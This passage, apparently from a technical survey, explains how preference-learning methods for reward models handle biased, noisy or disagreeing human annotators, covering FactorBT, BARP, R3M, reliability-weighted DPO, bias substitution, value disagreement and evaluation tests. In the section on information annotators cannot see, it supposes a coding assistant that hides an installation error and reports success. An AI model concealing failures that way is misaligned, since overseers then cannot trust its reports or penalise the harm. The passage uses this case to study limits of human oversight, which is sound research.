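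That can be very effective when the judge is right. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about 29 cognitive biases, with three-quarters of the labels favouring the biased answer. Accuracy rose from 42.4% before fine-tuning to 67.6% after it. With a fixed β, or one chosen at random for each label, it was about 2%, as expected from the length example, because neither change can turn a biased majority into a minority.

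The method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to find the cases where the judge had the two responses the wrong way round, so the direction of the correction came from outside the preference labels.

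### Modelling the bias itself

Another approach is to give the bias its own term in the formula. FactorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, introduced for crowdsourced ranking, supposes that a worker sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to something irrelevant, such as their position on the screen:

P(A preferred to B) = tσ(Δ) + (1 − t)σ(b·x)

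Here t is the probability that the worker judges the items. The vector x records how the items differ on the irrelevant features, and b measures how strongly the worker reacts to each. A worker who always clicks on the left has a low t and a large b for position. Crowd-BT would treat this worker as a random guesser.

BARP, as Shejole and colleagues summarise it, adds the bias to the reward gap instead:

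P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + θ(g_A − g_B))

where g is 1 for items in some group, such as long answers, and 0 for the rest, and θ is the annotator's bias towards that group.

The two formulas differ in much the same way as the flip and scale models. A large enough difference in quality overcomes the bias in BARP, whereas in FactorBT the bias determines a fixed share of answers no matter how obvious the right choice is.

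BARP fits the length example exactly with θ = 2.4, but FactorBT cannot fit it without putting length into the reward. A FactorBT worker who picks the accurate answer 88% of the time on pairs of equal length must be judging the items at least 76% of the time. That worker would therefore pick the shorter accurate answer at least 76% of the time, rather than the 40% in the example. BARP, however, cannot fit a worker who, half the time, clicks on the left answer whatever the items are, because it predicts almost no errors on very easy pairs.

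BARP's good fit does not show that length is a bias. As with the length term for AI judges, the labels determine only the total of 2.4, not how much of it belongs in the reward. If annotators differ, the developer can estimate from the labels how much more one favours long answers than another, but not who is unbiased. The developer could assume that long and short answers are equally good on average, but that would be wrong wherever the longer answers cover more.

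A calibration phase could replace that assumption. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by asking people to judge according to a reward function that the researcher already knows. The researcher could use the same data to estimate θ, because any preference for length that the known reward doesn't explain must be bias. This works if people have the same bias in calibration as in their ordinary work.

FactorBT avoids the ambiguity by using only features that the developer knows to be irrelevant. Screen position qualifies, especially if the developer randomises it, but length usually doesn't. In a simulation with about 40 labels per worker, FactorBT's estimates of how often workers judged the items themselves correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but its estimates of how workers reacted to the two irrelevant features correlated at only about 0.5. FactorBT may therefore identify biased workers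 more reliably than it identifies what biases them.

Bugakova and colleagues also tested FactorBT on the reading-level data from the Crowd-BT experiments. They added simulated workers who always chose the left passage, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable, while the other methods' accuracy fell. FactorBT was also the most accurate method on the original data, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias.

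They then had workers on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compare pages of search results. One test paired the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so Google should have won. The pages did not name the search engine, but some workers could recognise it from the design, and those workers tended to favour Yandex. With simulated left-clickers added, only FactorBT and ordinary Bradley–Terry ranked Google ahead throughout.

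In a second test, Yandex should have won because Google's results answered a slightly altered query. The researchers added some workers who always clicked on the left and others who always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both correctly ranked Yandex above Google, and Crowd-BT looked steadier although it models no biases. The researchers didn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the workers who always chose Yandex were always right in this test, so Crowd-BT could treat them as experts.

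### A separate correction for every label

A developer may not know which features cause errors. Three methods let each comparison have its own error, so they have at least as many unknowns as labels unless something restricts those errors.

R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds a shift δ in favour of the reported choice, whose probability becomes σ(Δ + δ). It assumes that most labels need no shift, and enforces this by adding λ|δ| to each label's loss. The best shift has a simple formula:

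δ = max[log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0]

R3M caps the pull of every label on the reward at λ. With λ = 0.5, a label that agrees with the model gets no shift. If the model puts the rejected response ahead by 3, the shift is 3, and the label pulls with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as one from clean data if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, but real error rates don't usually fall as a dataset grows. The theorem also uses a penalty so large that it always outweighs any improvement in fit from a shift. Every fitted shift is then zero, and R3M reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The same guarantee therefore applies to ordinary training, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M.

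The experiments use lower penalties, and their results are more encouraging. Applying R3M to DPO with Llama-2 7B raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Training once, discarding suspicious pairs and retraining gave 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue.

R3M makes the error in the length example worse. With λ = 0.5, the weight on length rises from 2.4 to 3.3 and the weight on accuracy from 2 to 2.6. The long incorrect answer then scores 0.7 higher than the short accurate one, instead of 0.4 higher. Votes for the accurate answer are in the minority on these pairs, so R3M treats them as outliers.

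*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes flipping-aware DPO, which uses the flip model but predicts each comparison's flip probability from its features. Luo and colleagues describe the predictor as a logistic regression and point out that the method is guaranteed to approach the truth only if this regression is correct.

With the true weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length, a flip probability of 63% on the conflicting pairs would explain the length example. A weight of 2.4 on length with no flips explains it equally well. Pairs with a larger difference in accuracy could separate the two explanations, but the results might support the wrong one. If the accurate answer is two units more accurate and one unit shorter, annotators with a constant taste for length will choose it 83% of the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry with the biased weight also predicts 83%, while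 the flip explanation predicts 37%.

### Reliability-weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues' own method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives each comparison a separate reliability in the flip model and assumes that most labels are fully reliable. It penalizes lowering a reliability below 1, but the penalty stops growing once the reliability is low enough. The reliability of a strongly contradicted label can therefore fall to 0, which reverses the label.

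Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and retraining the model. The reliability updates measure gaps in units of the gaps' typical spread. In one of the paper's settings, a label that the model contradicts by less than one unit keeps a reliability of 1. If the contradiction stays at 1.5 units, the reliability settles at about 0.71. At 2 units, it starts at 0.73 and falls to 0 over repeated updates.

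Luo and colleagues prove that, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the method approaches the right relative weights and identifies flips on pairs with large enough gaps. Unlike R3M's proof, theirs allows a fixed share of wrong labels. But it requires the initial DPO fit to have nearly the right relative weights, and the researchers note that flips related to a feature can prevent this. In the length example, the initial fit gives length more weight than accuracy.

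They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some labels at random. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
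| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO resists random reversals very well, though no better than PLC-DPO overall. It does so even though it reduced the reliability it assigned to only about 30% of the reversed labels, and to 11% to 13% of the others. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers reversed no labels, so part of the benefit may come from correcting errors in the original labels or from a generally more cautious loss. The proof does not cover the settings used for the language model.

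### Tests with errors that follow a feature

Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. A larger angle means the relative weights on different qualities are less accurate.

| Method | Random flips | Flips that follow a feature |
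|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| Ordinary DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Robust DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Penalised shift for each label, as in R3M | 22° | 33° |
| PLC-DPO | 22° | 33° |
| RW-DPO | 22° | 32° |

RW-DPO did best on the second kind of flip, but it removed only about 6% of the extra error that the flips caused. Its total error, which also counts the size of the weights, was a fifth lower than ordinary DPO's. Much of that improvement therefore came from correcting the scale of the reward, which retuning the drift penalty could also have done.

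Bukharin and colleagues tested another kind of systematic error on three simulated robots, using "myopic" annotators who gave too much weight to the end of each clip. R3M scored higher than ordinary training in all nine tests, by 0.01 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the score of a robot trained on the true reward. The largest gain was for a hopping robot, from 0.16 to 0.38, but most gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also chose each method's settings by how well the robot performed under the true reward, which a developer would not know.

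### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who correctly identifies a bias may still only replace it with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

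In the length example, suppose that the longer answer in every conflicting pair is also one unit more confident. The labels then determine only the sum of the length and confidence weights, 2.4, and training might give 1.2 to each. Removing the length term puts the short accurate answer ahead by 0.8 on the original pairs, so the correction seems to work. But the language model can now raise its reward by 0.4 by making a short answer one unit less accurate and two units more confident.

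Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each response. The difference appears only in what the language model writes after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. Their experiment changed the reward directly, not annotator reliability, but any method that reduces only the reward for length carries the same risk.

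### Information that annotators cannot see

The most complete correction would model what each annotator believed, as *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes. Even knowing those beliefs exactly may not be enough to determine the reward if annotators never see part of what the AI system did.

Suppose a coding assistant reports that it has installed a program. Sometimes the installation went cleanly, and sometimes the assistant hid an error message. Annotators see only the report, and the developer knows that they believe 90% of such installations are clean. If they judge the response by its expected reward, their choices depend on

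0.9 × reward of a clean installation + 0.1 × reward of a hidden error

If comparisons with other responses show that this sum is 1, a clean installation and a hidden error could both have a reward of 1, in which case hiding errors does no harm. The rewards could also be 1.5 for a clean installation and −3.5 for a hidden error. Both explanations predict the same choices in every comparison, so neither more labels nor a better estimate of β can distinguish them. Showing annotators the installation log would distinguish them, because annotators could then compare a clean installation with a hidden error directly.

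## Disagreement that comes from values and not from mistakes

The methods described so far score every annotator against one true preference. But people can disagree even when they have all the knowledge and time they need. One reader wants a blunt answer about a medical risk and another wants a gentle one, and more checking will not make them agree. A model with only one reward function counts at least one of their judgments as an error.

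### A split of 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of annotators have a reward gap of +1 between responses A and B, and 30% have a gap of −1. All of them are careful and follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The share choosing A is

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 59.2%

so pooled training learns a gap of 0.37. That is close to the average of the annotators' own gaps, 0.4.

If annotators split into the same two groups on every pair, a scale model with signed reliabilities fits everyone's choices perfectly. It gives the majority β = 1 and the minority β = −1, with a reward gap of 1 between A and B. The majority is large enough to meet the reliable-majority condition, so training should find this solution. Each minority vote for B then raises the reward of A. With the drift penalty of 0.5 used earlier, the language model gives answer A 88% of the time, compared with 68% after pooled training.

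If the minority cares much more, with a gap of −5, the average gap falls to −0.8, so people as a whole would be better off with B. Pooled training still puts A ahead, by 0.055. The signed model gives the minority β = −5 and keeps the gap at 1, so their strong objections to A count as unusually good evidence for A. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar 70/30 example to show that standard training favours the preference of a nearly indifferent majority, however much the minority stands to lose.

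The scale model also treats an annotator who cares less the same as one who is less careful. In the earlier example with a careful and a hurried annotator, pooled training learned a gap of 0.60 when the correct gap was 1. If the second annotator is instead just as careful as the first but cares a quarter as much, the average gap is 0.625. Pooled training is then nearly right, while the scale model still gives 1 and overstates the gap by 60%.

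If the minority disagrees with the majority on only half of the pairs, joint estimation sets the minority's β to 0, as if its members were guessing. The same thing happened to the two careful annotators when three others who preferred long answers outvoted them, and the labels look the same whether a majority shares a bias or a value.

### What annotators are there to do

Whether annotators in the minority are wrong depends on what the developer wanted from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choices count because they are a representative sample of the public. The table lists Coyne's examples and adds what an annotator's reliability would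 measure in each case.

| Role | Example | What reliability would measure | Is weighting justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Agreement with the designer | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Accuracy | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Care in reporting a view | Only against carelessness |
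| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Nothing relevant to the right to decide | No, apart from discarding random clicks |

The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly on how well the applicants agreed with them. In that setting, an annotator who disagrees with the designer is wrong by the standard of the task, so a low β is fair. A low β is also fair for questions about dosages, provided it reflects accuracy, but agreement with the majority is a poor substitute for accuracy even there. Coyne points out that people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss, and estimating reliability from agreement would lower their β for noticing them.

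When annotators serve as a sample of opinion, dissent is part of what the developer wants to measure. If 59% favour A, the model should learn that split, and correcting the minority's labels would misrepresent it. Random clicks are different because they reflect nobody's view. The case for keeping dissent is even stronger when annotators have decision-making authority. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature" and finds it incoherent to treat people as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing.

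Instructions seldom tell annotators which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement between annotators. If so, some annotators with low reliability scores answered carefully but understood the question differently. Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for each quality and giving annotators the role that suits it. This takes more computing power, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

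### The case for equal weights

When no fact settles a comparison, an annotator's estimated reliability measures how closely they vote with everyone else. Weighting votes by reliability therefore gives more influence to people who are already in the majority. It also undermines a common defence of majority rule, mentioned by Coyne, that people who lose on one issue have other chances to be in the majority. This is because each person has a single β, so someone who disagrees with most annotators about politeness also loses influence over comparisons of recipes.

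*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) divides users into types with different rewards, and shows that a single reward gives a well-defined training target only if it is an affine combination of the types' rewards (a weighted sum, plus a constant). The natural choice is the plain average. In the 70/30 example the average gap is 0.4. Pooled training misses this by 0.03, and the signed model misses it by 0.6.

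Weighting every label equally gives more influence to annotators who label more comparisons. Averaging the loss within each annotator, as Jin and colleagues do, removes that advantage, but the result still represents only the people the developer hired.

Weighting annotators equally also fails to recover their average utility when some people care more than others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

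Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels and an unconstrained score for each response, pooled training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another random response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this rewards broadly acceptable answers and can favour bland ones over distinctive ones. It also reduces the influence of intense preferences, which may sometimes be a virtue, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

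### How much disagreement is principled

The best direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. A pair counted as divided if annotators favoured opposite responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or declared ties. By this test, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

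These percentages alone are weak evidence of differing values. If four identical annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model on pairs with a gap of 2, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs through noise alone. But in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people on both sides called their own choice significantly better, which is harder to explain as random choice between similar answers.

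The researchers also looked for the reasons. They read 100 divided pairs from each dataset, drew up ten categories of cause, and had three of the authors classify 50 new pairs from each. Besides the length of answers, common causes were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt had more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
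| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement over a pair could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. That figure probably overestimates principled dissent. The researchers inferred motives from the text without asking the annotators, and their classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. A reader can also attribute a disagreement to a difference in format even when the annotator clicked carelessly. The inconsistent PRISM ratings described earlier also show that some apparent tastes are not stable opinions.

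Annotator errors explain too little of the disagreement for a reliability model to treat all of it as noise. Evaluation can also overlook this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs, it declared a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### What binary comparisons hide

A developer might hope to find the minority in the data and treat it separately. One anonymous label per person does not allow this. At least three populations would choose A 59.2% of the time:

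| Population | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| 70% have a gap of +1 and 30% a gap of −1 | 0.4 |
| Everyone has a gap of 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Everyone has a gap of 1 but misreports 30% of the time | 1 |

The last row is the flip model with q = 0.7. The same formula describes two groups with opposite preferences, where q is the majority's share. Mistakes and opposite preferences therefore lead to the same predictions on both easy and hard pairs, and more labels of this kind would never distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons of every pair are not always enough to determine which response has the higher average utility.

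Linking labels to people helps distinguish a divided population from one in which everyone misreports at random. If one person labels the same pair twice, the two answers will match 61% of the time in the divided population and 52% of the time under random misreporting. Telling these rates apart takes about 240 repeated pairs, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

An annotator's labels need not be repeats of the same comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two per annotator can identify the mix of types under mild structural conditions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for the "necessity of ternary preferences", and Raheja and Pochhi (2026),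 in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, repeat the claim that only rankings of three or more responses suffice. This looks too strong as a general rule. A ranking of three contains three comparisons by one person, so its advantage may come largely from knowing that the same person made them all.

Sun, Xu and Wei argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) for recording response times as well as choices, because a model shown only binary choices cannot adapt correctly to a new person, even with unlimited examples. They prove this only for a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Ordinary logistic regression on that person's choices would recover the reward in their setting, so the limit comes from the network and not from the binary labels.

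### Learning a range of rewards

Distributional preference learning keeps one model but has it predict a spread of rewards for each response. In the simpler version, response A has a mean reward μ_A and a standard deviation s_A, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

with Φ as in the Thurstone model. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. A wide spread warns the developer that something missing from the text, such as who the annotator was, affects the judgment.

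Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the mean-and-spread model was trained on both kinds of judgement without labels to distinguish them, it attributed 47% of the variation in reward to hidden factors, compared with 11% when it was trained on helpfulness judgements alone. They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, so that a response had to be acceptable under both standards to score well. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with fixed levels did so 13% of the time under this scoring rule, but 32% of the time when responses were scored by their average. The benefit therefore came from the cautious scoring rule, which gives strong objections something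 like a veto.

Identifying pairs that divide annotators is harder. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than one with agreement, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, while an improved mean-and-spread model scored 62% and 58% without losing accuracy. The improvement relied on having several judgments per pair and a record of how strong each annotator's preference was.

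We also cannot tell from the spread alone what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random errors and differences in values as hidden context, so a response that confuses people can have the same spread as one they judge differently because of their values.

### Calibrating each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps a shared reward model and adjusts its output to each person's use of the rating scale. The predicted score is

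score = slope × reward + offset

with a separate slope and offset for every rater. Estimates from a few ratings are noisy, so the method pulls them towards the population average. A rater's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. If V is three times τ², the result lies a quarter of the way from the average to the rater's own figure.

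Across 1,394 PRISM raters, calibrating for each rater lowered the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Predictions also improved when Raj fitted the calibration on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, so raters' habits are fairly stable. The method needs about five ratings per person to beat the population average. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It also pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which matters if minorities are among them.

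PEBS does little for disagreements about which response is better. Adjusting offsets alone produced most of the gain, but the offset cancels when one person compares two responses. The slope works like β in the scale model, and a positive slope never changes the order of two responses. Raj proves that accuracy on pairs cannot change when all slopes are positive, and it stayed at 68.3%. On MultiPref, where people express preferences instead of giving scores out of 100, the error fell by only 0.5%.

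### Separate rewards for people or groups

Personal or group reward models treat the disagreement as a real difference in preferences. In the 70/30 example, one model learns a gap of +1 and the other learns −1, so each user can have the answer they prefer. If the groups are unknown, an EM algorithm can alternate between assigning annotators to groups and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each group.

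The number of groups is hard to choose. When Aouad and colleagues simulated annotators who gave five labels each, two groups came closer to the population's average reward than pooled training did, but results got worse with three or five groups, probably because each group had too little data. Developers also have to fix the groups in advance, and may need to retrain when new kinds of users arrive. Personal models are also risky for factual questions, because a user who likes confident false answers will get more of them.

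A developer who releases one model for everybody must still combine the groups' preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the largest regret of any group. With gaps of +1 and −1, that means giving each answer half the time, whether the minority is 30% of the population or 3%. Jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority role, instead models every annotator and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count and in what proportion. Both methods make the choice of weights explicit instead of leaving it to a reliability estimate.

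### Counting only which side wins

The sign estimator needs no annotator groups and no record of who labelled what. It replaces the log-loss with a count of the labels the reward model predicts correctly, so only the majority's choice matters for each pair. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average reward if people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, meaning that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount.

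A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each a language model working from a real person's survey answers, to compare responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Ordinary training learned reward weights 63° away from the population average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs on which the learned reward contradicted the average from about 13% to under 8%, although the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly.

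With enough labels, the method could let a developer get the ranking right without estimating anyone's reliability, because random flips below 50% do not change which response wins a majority, and neither does a low but positive β.

The sign estimator learns the order of responses but not the size of the gaps between them, although the later training stage uses both. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Exact optimisation is impractical, so the researchers use a smooth approximation. The method also fails when the symmetry assumption is badly wrong. If 30% of people have a gap of −5 and the rest have a gap of +1, it returns the majority's preference, just as pooled training does.

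### Testing a dissenter

Before lowering an annotator's reliability, a developer can select ten pairs on which that person disagreed with the majority and show them again after some days, with the responses in swapped positions. The developer then counts how often the person dissents again. Someone who shares the majority's gap of 1 and dissented by chance will repeat a dissenting answer 27% of the time, while someone whose own gap is −1 will repeat it 73% of the time. A threshold of six repeats out of ten would flag about 90% of annotators with the opposite preference and 3% of those who dissented by chance.

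Noise cannot easily explain a result like that, but a stable error, such as reading the scale backwards, might. A few factual check questions will expose that error, because an annotator who makes it will get most of them wrong, whereas one with unusual values should do as well as anyone else.

That leaves people who understand the task but lack some relevant fact. Based on the definition of true preference, we can give them the missing knowledge and time, then ask again. A crowdworker who chose the answer with dead links will probably switch after trying to open them, while someone who wanted the shorter answer will still want it.

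## Testing the adjustment and choosing where to spend labels

A reward model with reliability terms will usually fit its training labels better than one without them because it has more parameters. Testing whether it also comes closer to the true preference requires labels from outside the training data. The same money could buy labels from different annotators, repeated questions or better training demonstrations, which sometimes help more than adjusting the formula.

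### Why held-out labels from the same annotators mislead

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on labels they set aside before training. Suppose the five annotators from the earlier example, three of whom prefer long answers, label equal numbers of pairs with and without a conflict between length and correctness. A reward model that always ranks the better answer first agrees with 62% of their held-out labels. A model that ranks the long incorrect answer first whenever there is a conflict agrees with 68%. Against trusted answers, the first model would score 100% and the second 50%.

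Agreement with held-out labels can also stay the same when a model improves. For the pair that a careful and a hurried annotator both labelled, pooled training learned a gap of 0.60, while the scale model recovered the true gap of 1. Both models put A first, so both agree with the same 64.7% of labels.

Something similar may have happened in *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which reversed 40% of the training labels in UltraFeedback and compared five ways of training a reward model. ROPO, a loss designed to tolerate noise, had the highest accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback labels (65.3%) and the lowest on RewardBench (55.3%). Ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored 62.6% and 66.5%. RewardBench also has different prompts, so ROPO's drop in rank may partly reflect poor generalisation. But a developer who looked only at the held-out labels would have picked the method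 that did worst on RewardBench.

### A test against simpler methods

A better test uses comparisons that have trusted answers and were not used in training or in setting anyone's reliability. Like good check questions, they should cover every subject and include pairs in which a suspected bias conflicts with quality. Mathematics and programming are convenient because a computer can check the answers.

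The test set has to be fairly large. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs and one is 2 percentage points more accurate, detecting that difference takes about 2,000 pairs at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With 500 pairs, the difference would have to be about 4 points or more to be detectable.

The developer then trains several simpler models on the same data, trying the same number of settings for each method. The developer chooses among the settings using a separate set of trusted pairs.

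| Simpler method | What it means if reliability modelling does better |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | The adjustment helps |
| Majority vote on each pair | The gain is more than the effect of outvoting stray labels |
| Dropping the worst annotators | Grading annotators works better than excluding some |
| One noise rate for everyone | The gain is more than general tolerance of noise |

Majority voting is a separate method only if pairs have several labels. If the reliability method also discards contested pairs, as RGPO does, one of the controls should discard them too.

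Robust DPO is a common choice for the last row. It assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, and replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the reported label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on the correct labels. The same formula works for a separate reward model. A label then pulls the gap towards the reported choice with a strength of

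(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) − σ(Δ)

where Δ is the reported choice's lead. With ε = 0.1 the first term is 1.125, so the pull never falls below 0.125, however large the lead. If a pair has only one label, a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit. The flip model with one q for everyone makes the same assumption about noise without this problem, so it is worth including as well.

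In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the robust loss raised average accuracy over five tests from 67.8% to 70.0% when 20% of training labels were reversed at random. With 40% reversed, its accuracy was 62.3%, slightly below the 62.8% from ordinary training. The robust loss is therefore a strong baseline at moderate noise levels. If a reliability model beats only pooled Bradley–Terry, its advantage may come entirely from noise tolerance.

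Accuracy on trusted pairs still doesn't reveal errors in the size of the gaps, such as the shrunken gaps that a pooled model learns when novices label all the contract questions. To detect them, a developer can have experts label some contract pairs and compare their choices with the model's predictions. On pairs with a true gap of 1, experts with β = 1 choose the better answer 73% of the time, while the pooled model predicts 56%. About 100 expert labels are enough to show the difference.

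The last step is to train a language model with each reward model and evaluate its output. Each reward model needs its own drift penalty, since with a shared penalty the comparison may only show which reward model's scale suited that penalty better.

### Shuffling the annotators' names

To test whether a gain depends on knowing who labelled what, a developer can shuffle the annotators' names across the labels, keeping the number of labels per name the same, then re-estimate the reliabilities and retrain the reward model. If the gain remains, it came from something else, such as a more tolerant loss or a change in the scale of the rewards. RE-PO's gains with a single virtual annotator show that a method can improve results without knowing who gave each label.

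A single shuffle may score unusually well or badly by chance. With 19 shuffles, the run with the real names has a 5% chance of scoring best of the 20 if names carry no information. Training 20 large reward models takes a lot of compute, but a developer can run this test on a small model or train only the final layer of a large one.

Shuffling also shows how much of the spread in estimated reliabilities is due to chance. If every annotator is 80% accurate and gives 184 labels (the MultiPref average), about 95% of annotators will score between 74% and 86%. If the shuffled reliabilities vary as much as the real ones, the data contain little evidence that annotators differ.

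Where annotators specialise, it helps to shuffle names both within each subject and across subjects. Shuffling within subjects removes differences between individuals but preserves the difference between, for example, recipe labels and contract labels. If the gain remains after shuffling within subjects but disappears after shuffling across them, the developer needs one reliability per subject rather than one per person.

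Using the annotators' names can also make the model worse. In the example with five annotators, joint estimation uses the names to identify the three who agree with one another, and so gives more weight to their preference for long answers. Shuffling the names would remove that effect and improve the model's agreement with the trusted answers.

### Calibration by annotator and subject

A reliability model also predicts how often each annotator will choose the higher-scoring response, and held-out labels can test those predictions. The developer groups an annotator's labels by the gap between the two responses' learned scores, then compares the predicted and actual share of choices for the higher-scoring response in each group. Individual annotators rarely have enough labels for this, so the developer may need to pool annotators with similar estimated reliabilities.

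This check can distinguish the scale model from the flip model. For the hurried annotator, who is right 56% of the time at a gap of 1, the scale model predicts 78% accuracy at a gap of 5 and the flip model predicts 63%. About 100 labels on such easy pairs would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

Averages over all subjects can hide large errors. Ana, the cook, labels nine recipes for every contract, and a single β of 0.92 predicts her overall accuracy almost exactly. But on contracts alone, it predicts 71% accuracy at a gap of 1, and she is right only 56% of the time.

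The same kind of breakdown would reveal the problem with the five annotators. Joint estimation treats the two careful ones as guessing, but they choose the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time when the answers are equally long and 20% of the time when length and correctness conflict. This shows that one reliability per person is inadequate, but determining which annotators are right requires trusted answers.

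### When a noisier annotator is worth asking

Reliability estimates can also guide whom to ask next. Under the scale model, the Fisher information that one label provides about a reward gap is

β²σ(βΔ)[1 − σ(βΔ)]

At a gap of 4, a label from an annotator with β = 1 provides 0.018 units of Fisher information about the gap, and a label from an annotator with β = 0.5 provides 0.026. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 57 labels from the more reliable annotator or about 38 from the noisier one.

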